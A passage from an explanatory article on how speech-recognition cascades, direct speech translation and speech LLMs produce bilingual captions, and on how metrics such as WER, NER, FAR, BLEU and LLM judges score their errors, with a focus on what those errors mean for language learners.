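# Reliability and bias of AI-generated bilingual captions and machine translation in language learning

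## How automatic captions and translations are made and what learners use them for

Automatic captions are on-screen text that software produces from the speech in a video, in the language of that speech. Automatic subtitles translate the speech into another language. Language learners use both, often at the same time. For example, a Spanish speaker watching an English documentary can have the English words on one line and a Spanish translation below it. For that viewer, Spanish is the first language (L1) and English is the second language (L2), a term that covers any language a person is learning. The English caption and Spanish subtitle together make bilingual captions. Researchers more often call them bilingual subtitles, and many use "subtitles" for any timed text on a screen.

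Human subtitlers used to write nearly all captions and translated subtitles. Much of what learners read now is raw machine output that nobody has corrected (translators call this correction "post-editing"). Fluent viewers can usually hear when a caption has a wrong word, but learners often turn the text on because the speech alone is too hard, so they are poorly placed to check the text against the speech.

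### One sentence through a cascade

Bilingual captions are usually produced by a cascade, in which automatic speech recognition (ASR) transcribes the speech and machine translation (MT) translates the transcript. For example, if the narrator of a nature film says, "The guide told us the bats sleep here all winter, so we kept our voices down," ASR turns the sentence into English text, which MT then translates.

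Automatic captioning starts with speech recognition. The software cuts the recording into very short slices and computes the most probable words from the sound and from patterns it has learned from large amounts of transcribed speech. If someone says "the bats are sleeping" on a windy recording, the software may well write "cats", because the two words differ by one consonant and both fit the sentence. The recogniser, or a separate program after it, also has to add punctuation. The translation depends on this punctuation because it marks where sentences begin and end.

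Segmentation, the division of text into lines and screens, follows rules based on how people read. A subtitle normally has one or two lines, and the 2020 paper *Is 42 the Answer to Everything in Subtitling-oriented Speech Translation?* takes its title from a common limit of 42 characters a line. The narrator's sentence has 77 characters. It would break most naturally after the comma, but the comma is the 49th character, so the break has to come somewhere less helpful, such as after "here".

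Each block of text then needs a start time and an end time. Timing the English is fairly easy because the recogniser can match words to moments in the recording. The Spanish has no recording of its own, so the system usually times the English blocks and maps those times onto the translated ones (Gaido, Papi and colleagues, 2024, *SBAAM! Eliminating Transcript Dependency in Automatic Subtitling*).

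The translation program receives only text. A good result would be "El guía nos dijo que los murciélagos duermen aquí todo el invierno, así que bajamos la voz." At 91 characters, this is too long for two full lines, so the software must shorten it or spread it over two screens. The program must also choose between *el guía* (a man) and *la guía* (a woman), a distinction the English word "guide" doesn't make. If the recogniser wrote "cats" instead of "bats", the translation will have *gatos* in a Spanish sentence that looks correct. Such an error, wrong in meaning but correct as language, is a fluent error.

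The last step is displaying the captions. If the sentence takes four and a half seconds to speak, the English alone appears at about 17 characters per second, and adding the Spanish underneath raises the rate to about 37. Few learners could read both lines in that time, so most will have to favour one.

A cascade system translates its own transcript, so a mistake in the transcript can carry over into the translation. If the system mishears a word as "cats", a learner comparing the two caption lines sees "cats" above and *gatos* below, which match even though both are wrong.

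### Direct systems and large language models

Engineers have tried for years to do without the intermediate transcript, which passes on errors, discards intonation and can't be used for languages that have no written form. The 2020 paper on the 42-character line presented an early system that turned English speech directly into subtitle text. *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (Papi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022) then described a single model that produced both subtitles and their timing. It outperformed a cascade trained on the same data in seven language pairs, but its timing still relied on captions. Gaido and colleagues removed that dependence by using the model's attention scores, the internal weights that link each piece of output to a stretch of sound. Human correctors then had to make about 24% fewer timing adjustments than with the best earlier method.

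Learners who use bilingual captions need the transcript as well as the translation, but a direct system outputs only the Spanish line. The English line has to come from a separate speech recogniser, so the two lines can contradict each other. That might even help learners, since a contradiction is at least visible.

A newer design attaches an audio component to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, so that the LLM can take speech as input. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these speech LLMs with twelve cascades and four direct systems, across 13 language pairs and nine conditions such as noise, accents and hesitant speech. Cascades that paired a good recogniser with an LLM were the most reliable overall. The best speech LLMs, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in several settings, and direct systems without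 an LLM trailed both. When native speakers scored a small sample out of 100, the averages were close, at 81.7 for the leading cascade, 80.4 for the speech LLM and 78.3 for the direct system. All the models in the main comparison had fewer than 32 billion parameters and were released by the end of 2025, so the ranking may not hold for the larger models of late 2026.

The evidence on noisy recordings conflicts. In Papi and colleagues' tests, nearly all the speech LLMs held up at least as well as the cascades. Their inspection of the output suggested a reason. Under noise, the cascades' recognisers often produced words that nobody had spoken, and the LLM, with no access to the sound, repeated or elaborated on them. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found the reverse. Billa compared each speech LLM with a cascade built around the same language model, and the speech LLM's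 advantage on clean recordings became a deficit of up to 7.6% when the noise was as loud as the voice. Billa also showed that the speech LLMs form a literal transcript internally and need it to do their tasks. On this account, they work mostly as cascades do. Billa's matched comparison is the fairer test of whether access to the sound helps, although Papi and colleagues covered more languages and systems. A learner watching street interviews cannot yet assume that the newer design will handle the noise better.

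LLMs can also improve the translation step alone, because they can process a whole transcript, whereas older programs worked sentence by sentence. This context helps because a pronoun may refer to somebody named two minutes earlier, and a nickname should have the same translation in every episode. In *Breaking Babel*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system of cooperating LLM agents for translating television series. It keeps a memory of names, characters, background knowledge and idioms, sends each sentence to several specialised translation agents, and uses a judging model to select and refine the best version. It had the lowest error penalty in all 15 target languages and regional varieties, on average 6.9% below the strongest rival agent system. An LLM assigned those penalties. The system started from existing subtitle files, so the figures exclude speech recognition errors.

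Live tools cannot work that way. *Context-Aware Subtitle Translation on CPU* (Wong and Weng, 2026) describes a browser extension that adds a Chinese line under a streaming service's English subtitles. It has about half a second to translate each subtitle and can use only the three before it as context. This is harmless when a sentence fits on one screen, but when a sentence runs on, the extension has to translate the first half without the second. The problem is worse for a language such as Japanese, where the verb for "told" normally comes after everything that was told. If the screen changed after "here" in the narrator's sentence, "all winter" would belong before a verb that the program had already written. Even three earlier subtitles helped somewhat. On 1,820 test subtitles, the version with context usually produced the same or an equally good translation, but where two LLM judges had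 a preference, they chose the version with context 62% of the time.

### Where learners meet the output

YouTube offers automatic captions in more than sixty languages and publishes them without waiting for anyone to check them, according to *Use automatic captioning*, its help page for video makers. The company warns that accents, dialects, mispronunciations and background noise can cause errors in the captions, and tells creators to review them. By default, YouTube also replaces potentially offensive words with a blank in brackets, so a learner may hear a word without seeing how it is spelled.

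The University of Florida (UF/IFAS) guide *How to Start Automatic Translation on YouTube* tells viewers to turn on the automatic English captions and then pick "Auto Translate" from the same menu. The viewer thereby sets up a cascade, in which the automatic captions become the source text for the translation. An accessibility guide from SFI advises video makers to upload a checked caption file because translation quality depends on the source text as well as the language pair.

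Outside class, many learners regularly watch foreign films on streaming services, as Baranowska (2025) notes in *What watching subtitled movies does to the learner*. Browser extensions serve these learners. Dioco's *Language Reactor*, which has two million users according to Google's extension store, adds subtitles in two languages and a pop-up dictionary to Netflix and YouTube. It also machine-translates books and web pages that the learner imports. Linglass' *Dual Subtitles for YouTube & Netflix* makes flashcards from what the learner has watched and schedules them for repeated review. Each card has a sentence, its translation and a picture from the video.

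Tools differ in which subtitle lines they generate. Wong and Weng's extension keeps the official English subtitle and adds only a machine-generated Chinese line, while other tools generate both lines. LiveSub's *英語のリスニングに、原文と和訳の字幕を同時に出す方法（無料・ブラウザだけ）* (2026), a Japanese guide to a free website for listening practice, describes a complete cascade inside the browser. The site takes the sound from another tab, recognises the English on the user's own computer, and passes the text to Chrome's built-in translator. Both lines appear a second or two after the speech. The guide suggests listening with only the English line and checking the Japanese afterwards.

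Tools that look alike can also differ in quality. When Wong and Weng's judges compared DeepL and Google Translate translations of the same English subtitles, DeepL had a win rate of 0.64, where 0.5 would mean no preference. A learner may not know which service supplies the translated line.

Teachers use these programs too. *Subtitling for EFL Video* (Lees, 2026), a review for teachers of English as a foreign language (EFL), recommends services such as VEED.io that automatically transcribe an uploaded video and let the teacher edit the result. Learners can also paste an article, an essay draft or a puzzling line of dialogue into a translation site or chatbot and study the answer for as long as they need, whereas captions appear at the speed of speech and disappear after a few seconds. If the learner is using a chatbot, they can ask it to explain the answer.

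### Why text on the screen helps

Speech has no spaces between words, so a beginner hears "told us the bats" as one run of sound and may not know how many words it contained. As Lees explains, captions let learners divide up that run, pick out unfamiliar words and notice words they have met before. Captions also connect sound to spelling, which matters in English, where "though", "through" and "tough" look similar but sound different. The text stays on screen for a few seconds, while the sound disappears. Subtitles in the L1 supply the meaning, so that viewers who would otherwise have given up can follow the story.

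Much of the research concerns incidental vocabulary learning, in which people pick up words while attending to the content rather than studying the language. Bilingual captions give the written form and the meaning together, which should help with this kind of learning. However, Xie (2025), in *Examining Chinese Efl Learners' Incidental Vocabulary Learning Through Subtitled Videos*, notes that some studies confirm an advantage for bilingual captions and others contradict it.

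A recent experiment suggests that the answer depends partly on what counts as knowing a word. In *Word- and learner-related factors and incidental vocabulary learning from viewing bilingual-subtitled videos*, Teng (2026) had 84 learners of English in China watch a documentary with or without bilingual subtitles, and tested their vocabulary before and after in four ways. In the meaning tests, learners were given an English word and had to supply its meaning (recall) or pick it out (recognition). In the form tests, they were given the meaning and had to supply or pick out the English word.

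| Test | Chance of learning an unknown word with bilingual subtitles |
|---|---|
| Meaning recognition | 90% |
| Meaning recall | 67% |
| Form recognition | 12% |
| Form recall | 0.7% |

After watching, learners could say what two in three of the previously unknown words meant but could produce hardly any of them. Producing a word is normally harder than understanding it, but this gap is very wide. Words that occurred often or mattered to the content were easier to learn, and more proficient students gained more. Because Teng compared captions in both languages with no captions at all, the experiment cannot show which language's captions produced the gains.

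In *Effects of bilingual and monolingual subtitles on incidental acquisition of multiword expressions*, Li (2025) compared how well learners picked up these expressions from bilingual subtitles, captions alone and L1 subtitles alone. They learned the meanings best with bilingual subtitles, as one would expect when a translation is on screen, but they learned the forms equally well with captions alone.

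Eye-tracking results are consistent with this. In *Examining the effectiveness of bilingual subtitles for comprehension* (2023), viewers with bilingual subtitles spent significantly more time on the L1 line than on the L2 line, and less time on the L2 line than viewers who had captions alone. In *The integration of auditory and textual input in vocabulary learning*, Wang (2025) found that when an unknown word came up, learners with bilingual subtitles could match the L1 translation to the L2 sound but often skipped the written L2 word. This could partly explain Teng's 0.7%. However, time spent on a line is only a rough guide to what a viewer gets from it, and the 2023 study found no significant relation between reading time and comprehension.

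The L1 line takes less effort to read, which is one reason to favour it. Lee, Lee and Choi (2025), in *First- and second-language subtitles and cognitive load*, measured cognitive load, or mental effort, in 25 Korean undergraduates. Each student watched six short videos, one easy and one hard with each type of subtitle: Korean, L2, and Arabic, which none of them could read. Electroencephalography (EEG) recorded the brain's electrical activity, and the students rated their effort after each video. Compared with Arabic subtitles, Korean subtitles lowered the load on both measures. L2 subtitles lowered it only in the students' ratings, with no significant difference in the EEG. The pattern was the same for easy and hard videos.

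The experiment had 25 participants, so it may have been too small to detect an EEG effect for L2 subtitles. It also compared readable subtitles with unreadable text rather than an empty screen, which may make readable subtitles look a little better than they are. No participant saw two readable lines at once. Li offers a hint about that situation, having found that working memory predicted how many new expressions learners picked up, and that it mattered more with bilingual subtitles than with subtitles in a single language.

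### If the L1 line is wrong

Together, these studies make it likely that learners who see both lines get the meaning of new words mainly from the L1. If they do, an error in that line may teach them a wrong meaning. For example, a Spanish subtitle might render "actually" as *actualmente*, which means "currently". The English line is right, the Spanish reads well, and nothing in the picture contradicts it. A learner who skipped the English word would have no reason to doubt the Spanish one, and would rehearse the mistake for weeks if they made a flashcard from that subtitle.

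This is an inference that experiments have to test. Teng, Li and Wang compared kinds of text but did not compare correct text with incorrect text. Learners might notice that a translation does not fit the scene, forget it by the next day, or meet the word again with a better translation. Prior knowledge may protect more proficient learners. By the same reasoning, errors in the L2 line may do less damage to vocabulary, since learners seem to take so little from it, but that is also an untested guess.

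### Reliability and bias

How much harm errors do also depends on how they are distributed. Reliability is how often and how badly the output is wrong, while bias is a tendency for errors to fall on certain speakers, languages or groups, or a habitual preference for one rendering over another. A recogniser that gets one word in twenty wrong for every speaker is somewhat unreliable but not biased. Another might get one word in fifty wrong for newsreaders and one in five for people with a regional accent, and still average one in twenty on a test made up mostly of newsreaders. That average would be of little use to a learner who listens mainly to people with that accent.

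The guide in the cave shows the other form of bias. The English does not give the guide's sex, so *el guía* is a defensible translation. But a program that translates every guide as a man and every nurse as a woman, whatever the context, is biased, even though each sentence may pass as correct. Papi and colleagues tested for this with English sentences in which a pronoun reveals whether a worker is a man or a woman. They fed text from the same recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, to different language models. With Gemma3, the score for women was 26% below the score for men. With Tower+, a model specialised in translation, it was 4% above. Yet on ordinary clean speech, the two combinations scored almost the same for translation from English, 92.9 and 93.2, a difference most readers would not notice.

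## How caption and translation errors are counted

A single score can leave out a lot, and what it leaves out depends on its formula. Some scores count wrong words, some weigh how much errors damage the meaning, and some measure how closely a translation resembles a human one. Engineers developed them to compare programs, and subtitling researchers developed them to check broadcasts and train subtitlers. Neither group had language learners in mind, so a figure such as "98% accurate" may be less informative to a learner than it seems.

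### Word error rate

The usual measure of speech recognition is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. Each change is a substitution (S), a deletion (D) or an insertion (I), and N is the number of words spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100

Word accuracy is 100% minus the word error rate (WER). For Chinese and other scripts whose characters stand for words or parts of words, researchers usually count character errors instead of word errors.

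Chan, Kruger and Doherty, in *Comparing the impact of automatically generated and corrected subtitles on cognitive load*, used this measure on YouTube's automatic captions for 25 minutes of an economics lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They counted 1,160 errors and published a word accuracy of 68.88%, which is the result of dividing by the 3,727 words in the automatic captions:

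(3,727 − 1,160) / 3,727 × 100 = 68.88%

The formula, however, calls for the number of words spoken. The nearest available count is the 3,776 words of the corrected transcript:

(3,776 − 1,160) / 3,776 × 100 = 69.28%

The choice of denominator makes little difference here because the two texts are almost the same length. It would matter more if the software had skipped a lot of speech. Suppose a recogniser drops 250 of 1,000 spoken words and gets the rest right. Its accuracy is 75%, but dividing the 250 errors by the 750 caption words would give 67%.

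Even 69.28% is slightly too high, because the error count leaves out a few student remarks that appear in the corrected transcript but that the automatic captions missed altogether. If those remarks totaled 50 words, accuracy would be 67.96%.

A larger problem is that WER gives every word the same weight. The lecturer said "of the supply and demand model" and the caption read "supply demand model". Three of the six words are missing, so the WER for that line is 50%, yet a reader loses nothing. Soon afterwards, "what happens when a demand curve shifts" became "what happens the main kar ships". That line has five errors in seven words, a WER of 71%. The demand curve is one of the lecture's topics, and a student who didn't already know the term could not work it out from the caption. The difference between 50% and 71% greatly understates how much worse the second caption is for that student.

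WER also depends on what counts as the same word. Before comparing two transcripts, programs normally remove differences that seem unimportant, such as capital letters, and some also standardise spellings and contractions. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) transcribed recordings in 52 languages with two recognisers and scored the same transcripts under three sets of rules. Average WER was 43.4% with a widely used library, 39.6% with the rules that accompany the Whisper recogniser, and 35.7% with their own software, OpenWER.

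Part of the difference comes from compound words. OpenWER accepts a compound whether the recogniser writes it as one word, as two or with a hyphen. In a separate comparison, this rule lowered average WER from 27.7% to 25.3%, with much larger reductions in some languages. A learner who compares published error rates for two languages may therefore be comparing spelling conventions as much as recognisers. However, the rule also treats "setup" and "set up" as the same, and learners of English have to know that the first is a noun and the second a verb.

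OpenWER reports punctuation and capitalization errors separately, whereas most word error rate (WER) calculations ignore them. In December 2024, the researchers transcribed 1,000 English recordings. The service with the lowest WER (8.8%) had a punctuation error rate of 21.1%, while another had a WER of 25.1% but a punctuation error rate of 13.0%. Punctuation errors matter for bilingual captions because the translation depends on the punctuation.

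### Weighting errors by severity

Live subtitlers often shorten what they hear, and word error rate (WER) counts every omitted word as an error. *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling* (Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, 2017) gives the example of a 25-word remark padded with "well", "you know", "I mean" and "isn't it, really?". The subtitler reduces it to two short sentences with the same meaning. Under WER, this counts as 12 errors, for an accuracy of 52%.

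Romero-Fresco had introduced the NER model in 2011 to deal with such cases. A human rater compares the subtitles with the speech and gives each error a penalty:

NER accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is now the number of words in the subtitles. E is the total penalty for editing errors, in which the subtitler lost or changed something, and R is the total for recognition errors. The rater looks for damage to "idea units", stretches of speech built around one verb and usually about seven words long. A minor error, such as a missing apostrophe, adds 0.25 to the penalty and leaves the meaning easy to follow. A standard error adds 0.5. Viewers can tell that something is wrong but not what the speaker said, as when "Halloween" becomes "hell of even". A serious error adds 1 and creates a false statement that viewers could believe, such as a 50% spending cut when the speaker said 15%. Cutting words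 without losing information carries no penalty, so the shortened remark scores 100%.

Live subtitles need a score of at least 98% to pass under the model. Regulators, broadcasters and subtitling companies in eight countries use it, according to the GALMA Observatory, a research group on media accessibility. Whether the same threshold suits every country is still open to debate, as *Assessing live subtitling quality across languages and cultures* acknowledges.

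The NER score weights errors by severity, so a score of 98% does not mean that two words in a hundred are wrong. A ten-minute programme of 1,500 words can lose 30 points and still reach the 98% pass mark. That allows 120 minor errors, or 30 serious ones (believable falsehoods) at an average of three a minute.

NER and WER scores cannot be converted into each other either. "The main kar ships" contains five word errors, but a NER rater would probably record a single standard error. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen report in *Fit for What Purpose?* that automatic captions in English and Spanish average just above 98% on NER. Recognisers have improved since the MIT lecture study, but comparing that 98% with the lecture's 69% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

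For subtitles that translate live speech, Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker replaced editing errors with translation errors (T):

NTR accuracy = (N − T − R) / N × 100

Translation errors can affect content, through omissions, additions and substitutions, or form, through faulty grammar, terminology or style. The weights are still 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but the two higher levels are now called "major" and "critical". The threshold is still 98%, which equals 5 on a ten-point scale. Each further point on that scale requires another 0.4 percentage points.

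Suppose a passage from the bat documentary has 200 words of Spanish subtitles. Two awkward phrases count as minor errors. A missing sentence explaining why the bats need quiet counts as a major error. The subtitles also translate "The guide told us not to touch the bats" as *El guía nos dijo que tocáramos los murciélagos* ("The guide told us to touch the bats"), which counts as a critical error.

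Total penalty = (2 × 0.25) + 0.5 + 1 = 2

NTR accuracy = (200 − 2) / 200 × 100 = 99%

The passage passes, although one line reverses the guide's instruction. It would still reach 98% with two more critical errors.

In Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker's own worked example, a student subtitled a scene from *The Shawshank Redemption* live into Spanish. The first line had "you left" where the narrator was talking about the prison warden, yet the 162 words of subtitles scored 98.76%, or 7 out of 10, and the written assessment called their quality good. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker's model requires a written assessment alongside the percentage. The assessment covers delay, speed and the flow of the text, and it overrides the percentage if the two disagree. They concede that, in practice, people usually focus on the percentage.

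The weights can also penalise omitting part of a sentence more than omitting all of it. If a subtitle omits three ingredients from a recipe, the penalty is 0.75, but the penalty for omitting the whole sentence is only 0.5. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker defend this by arguing that viewers who get no recipe cannot get the wrong one. This reasoning applies fairly well to learners, who know something is missing when they hear a sentence and see no text, but may mistake a partial subtitle for the whole sentence.

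### Penalties for each subtitle

Prepared subtitles have no such time pressure, so raters can expect more of them. *The FAR model* (Pedersen, 2017) proposes scoring them in three areas: functional equivalence (whether they convey what the speaker meant), acceptability (whether they are correct and natural in the viewer's language) and readability (whether viewers can read them comfortably). Errors of meaning carry double penalties.

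| Severity | NER and NTR | FAR, errors of meaning | FAR, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Standard or major | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Serious or critical | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The rater adds up the penalties in each area and divides by the number of subtitles, so a lower score is better. If the 200-word bat passage fills 25 subtitles, the reversed instruction (2 points) and the missing sentence (1 point) give a functional equivalence score of 3/25 = 0.12. The two awkward phrases, at 0.25 points each, give an acceptability score of 0.5/25 = 0.02. There is no pass mark, but a reader can see from these scores that the main problem is meaning rather than style.

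The readability score accounts for timing, which the WER, NER and NTR formulas leave out. Unless local guidelines differ, Pedersen suggests penalising any subtitle faster than 15 characters per second (cps) and treating 20 cps as a standard error. If five of the 25 subtitles ran at 20 cps, the readability score would be 5 × 0.5/25 = 0.10. A subtitle slightly out of time with the speech gets a minor penalty, and one off by more than a whole utterance gets a serious one. A bad break between two subtitles gets a larger penalty than a bad break between two lines.

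The MIT lecture shows why timing needs a separate measure. The corrected captions were the reference for calculating WER, so their own WER was zero by definition. Their average speed was close to that of the automatic captions (14.2 and 13.3 cps), but 32% of them ran at 20 cps or faster, compared with 10% of the automatic ones. Students who saw the corrected captions did not learn more, and Chan and colleagues think speed may be part of the reason.

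Bilingual captions make the problem worse, because FAR rates only the translated line and has no penalty for the combined reading speed of the two lines.

Software can now do some of this checking. *Using Generative-AI Speech-to-Text Output to Provide Automated Monitoring of Television Subtitles* (2026) describes a trial system that transcribes a programme's speech, aligns the transcript with the broadcast subtitles, and flags late subtitles and missing words. It can chart results for 24 hours of television, far more than human raters could check, but it still needs human oversight.

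### Comparing a translation with a human reference

Developers who test translation programs on thousands of sentences cannot pay people to rate every sentence in every test, so they use automatic metrics. Most of these metrics compare the program's output with a human translation of the same text, called a reference.

BLEU, published in 2002, counts matching words. It takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference (p₁), then the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences (p₂, p₃ and p₄), and combines them:

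BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4) × 100

BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference for "the bats sleep here all winter" is *los murciélagos duermen aquí todo el invierno*. One program uses the Spanish word for "cats" instead of "bats", and another writes a good sentence meaning "here the bats hibernate".

| Output | Matching sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU |
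|---|---|---|
| *los gatos duermen aquí todo el invierno* | 6/7, 4/6, 3/5, 2/4 | 64 |
| *aquí los murciélagos hibernan* | 3/4, 1/3, 0/2, 0/1 | 0 |

The false translation scores 64 and the true one scores 0. Developers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where such distortions partly cancel out, but translations that happen to use the reference's wording still have an advantage. This affects subtitles more than most texts because good subtitlers constantly rephrase and shorten.

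BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model converts each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and words with related meanings get similar lists. The metric pairs each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two average similarities. *Hibernan* would get some credit for being close in meaning to *duermen*. But "cats" and "bats" both name animals and appear in the same place in the sentence, so the wrong noun may get a good deal of credit too.

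Learned metrics such as BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are language models trained on translations that people have already rated, so that they predict the rating a person would give. They usually agree with human judgments better than word matching does, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026). They are less dependable on languages and kinds of text that were not in their training data. Most give a number without showing where the error is, though xCOMET also marks the faulty words.

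Some learned metrics compare the translation with the source text instead of a reference translation, so they don't penalise valid paraphrases for differing from the reference. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports that these metrics now perform as well as those that use a reference. In a cascade, however, the source text is the recogniser's transcript. If the transcript wrongly has "cats", *gatos* is a correct translation of it, and a metric that compares only those two texts can't detect the mistake.

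Developers can also improve their scores by having a program produce several translations and keep the one that a quality metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers' report on the main annual machine translation competition, warns that an automatic ranking may favour such programs. It treats its own ranking as provisional until people have rated the output.

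Schlüter, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Jaki (2026), in *Quality and Comprehensibility of Interlingual Subtitles Produced by Humans or with Machines*, compared several measures on the German subtitles that three tools produced for eight minutes of an English television drama. BLEU, BLEURT and BERTScore all ranked the tools in the same order as the functional equivalence scores from a human rater using FAR. However, the second-ranked tool had the worst readability, mainly because it split sentences in the wrong places. The automatic metrics could not have detected these splits, because the researchers had removed the time codes and realigned the text before running them.

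The same study calculated Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences. The human subtitles scored 72 and the three tools scored 72 or 73, although their error rates differed widely. Formulas of this kind estimate how easy a text is to read, assuming that it makes sense.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use an LLM to do the rating. Jin and colleagues' results for their television subtitling system are based on LLM ratings, as are Wong and Weng's for their browser extension.

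Almaghout and colleagues' study, dated October 2026, examined how far to trust LLMs as raters of translations. It used two rating schemes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater marks the exact words at fault and gives each error a category and a severity. A major error carries a penalty of 5 points, a minor one 1 and a punctuation error 0.1. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater marks errors by severity alone and gives an overall score. Four LLMs and human annotators rated the same translations, including a test set in 70 language pairs. The source texts came from web pages, but the researchers had never released the test set, so the models could not have been trained on its human ratings.

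The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.667 is the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The LLMs almost never reached it, and neither did the humans. On ESA scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with one another in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly worse in 20.

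The models had particular trouble with small errors. Almaghout and colleagues scored agreement between raters, with 1 meaning that two raters marked all the same errors. For minor errors in the MQM data from WMT's 2023 competition, two human raters scored 0.33 with each other, while the models scored between 0.12 and 0.17 with the human raters. For punctuation, the human raters scored 0.28 and no model scored above 0.06.

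The most striking failure was in Egyptian Arabic, where about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the Egyptian variety requested. The human raters gave these translations zero, as instructed. The LLMs had the same instructions but gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate. If an LLM approved subtitles like these, a learner of Egyptian Arabic would be studying the wrong variety. The finding is also relevant to Jin and colleagues' results, since their target languages included regional varieties.

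This study's findings may not generalise far. The four models were well behind the strongest ones available by late 2026, and most of them did little or no step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used one prompt for each scheme. They also had to exclude the speech portion of the 2025 competition data, the material closest to subtitles, because of YouTube's access restrictions.

Still, other work supports a distinction between ranking whole systems and judging individual segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large LLMs did well at ranking systems, but older metrics that use a human reference translation did better on segments. Even small models may be enough for rankings. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems more closely than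 traditional learned metrics did.

A ranking can help a learner choose a translation service. While watching a film, though, the learner needs to know whether each subtitle is right, and automatic evaluation methods are weakest at judging single lines. A subtitle can also be impossible to judge alone if its sentence began in an earlier one. WMT (2026) made evaluating translations in context a main focus of its 2026 task.

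### How far human raters agree

Human ratings are the standard for all these metrics, so disagreement between raters limits how reliable any of them can be. Supporters of NER and NTR report very little disagreement. According to Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, a two-year project by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, found that NER scores from different raters varied by 0.1%. In a first test of NTR, ten raters differed by an average of 0.3 on the ten-point scale, mostly over style.

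These differences look smaller than they are because the scores cluster near the top of the scale. On the NTR scale, 0.3 of a point is 0.12 percentage points. In a programme of 1,500 words, that is a penalty of 1.8, enough to include a critical error that only one rater noticed. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker say that raters would have to disagree about 40 minor errors in such a programme to shift the mark by a whole point, but their conversion table gives 24. Two raters can also reach the same total by marking different errors.

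Agreement is much lower in studies that measure whether raters marked the same words. In Almaghout and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 data, the human agreement score was 0.51 even when an overlap of one character counted as a match. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, agreement between two rounds of human MQM scores was close to zero or negative. Raters did agree almost perfectly on Egyptian Arabic, because most of the translations had the same glaring fault.

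Pedersen says the FAR model's greatest weakness is probably its subjectivity. Schlüter and colleagues had one trained rater review the subtitles several times, with breaks in between. This makes the ratings more consistent but cannot show whether a second rater would agree. Some errors also fit two categories. An overly literal translation may be both unnatural and misleading, and the penalty is twice as high if the rater counts it as an error of meaning.

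Software may help people count errors. NER scoring is slow and complicated, so Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe (2024) built a tool that automates part of it. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which ESA raters who started from an AI system's suggestions marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without help. The raters with suggestions also agreed with each other more often, though some of that agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions.

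### Accuracy for viewers and accuracy for learners

The evidence that these scores are valid comes mostly from viewers and professional raters. In Polish research that Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker cite, for example, NER results correspond well with viewers' impressions of subtitle quality. But the subtitles were meant to let viewers follow the programme, and a learner may follow it and still pick up something false about the language.

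One of Pedersen's examples shows this. In a film with amateur Swedish subtitles, a character finds a book described as a novel, and the subtitle calls it *en novel*, a misspelling of *novell*, the Swedish for "short story". Pedersen counts this as a minor error of meaning, with a penalty of 0.5, because the book on screen is short and the plot does not depend on it. That is reasonable for film viewers, but "novel" and *novell* are classic false friends, and the subtitle confirms the wrong meaning for a Swede learning English. By the same logic, translating "actually" as the Spanish *actualmente* would be a minor error in many scenes.

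FAR also has what Pedersen calls a strong fluency bias. It is based on the idea that good subtitles let viewers forget they are reading, so it penalizes noticeable errors more heavily. A misspelling that makes a word unreadable is a serious error, while one that produces a different word is only a standard error. Pedersen's reason is that viewers of translated subtitles can often understand some of the dialogue and correct the text themselves. Many learners cannot do that yet. NER suits them better because it penalizes believable falsehoods more than obvious nonsense.

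On other points, NER is too lenient for learners. It gives the shortened version of the 25-word remark 100%, but someone using captions to follow natural English may want the parts that the subtitler removed. "Isn't it, really?" is hard to catch at full speed and is part of how people talk. For that learner, the 52% from the WER method is closer to the truth. NER also counts the insertion of a small word as a minor error, but articles and prepositions are among the things learners use captions to check.

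A score for learners would have to give extra weight to the words and structures they are trying to learn, which vary from one lesson to the next. OpenWER could be a starting point because it keeps each word's original form and any labels throughout the comparison, which lets researchers calculate separate error rates for nouns or proper names. A teacher's vocabulary list could supply the labels instead. For the MIT lecture, errors in "demand", "curve" and "shifts" would then count for more than errors in "of" and "the".

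## What error analyses of automatic subtitles find

An accuracy score doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a learner should expect. To find out, researchers compare each subtitle with what the speaker said and record what went wrong and how badly. This is slow, so most studies cover only a few minutes of video. Such small samples are weak evidence of how often errors occur in general, but the examples they contain are good evidence of how errors come about.

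### Eight minutes of a police drama

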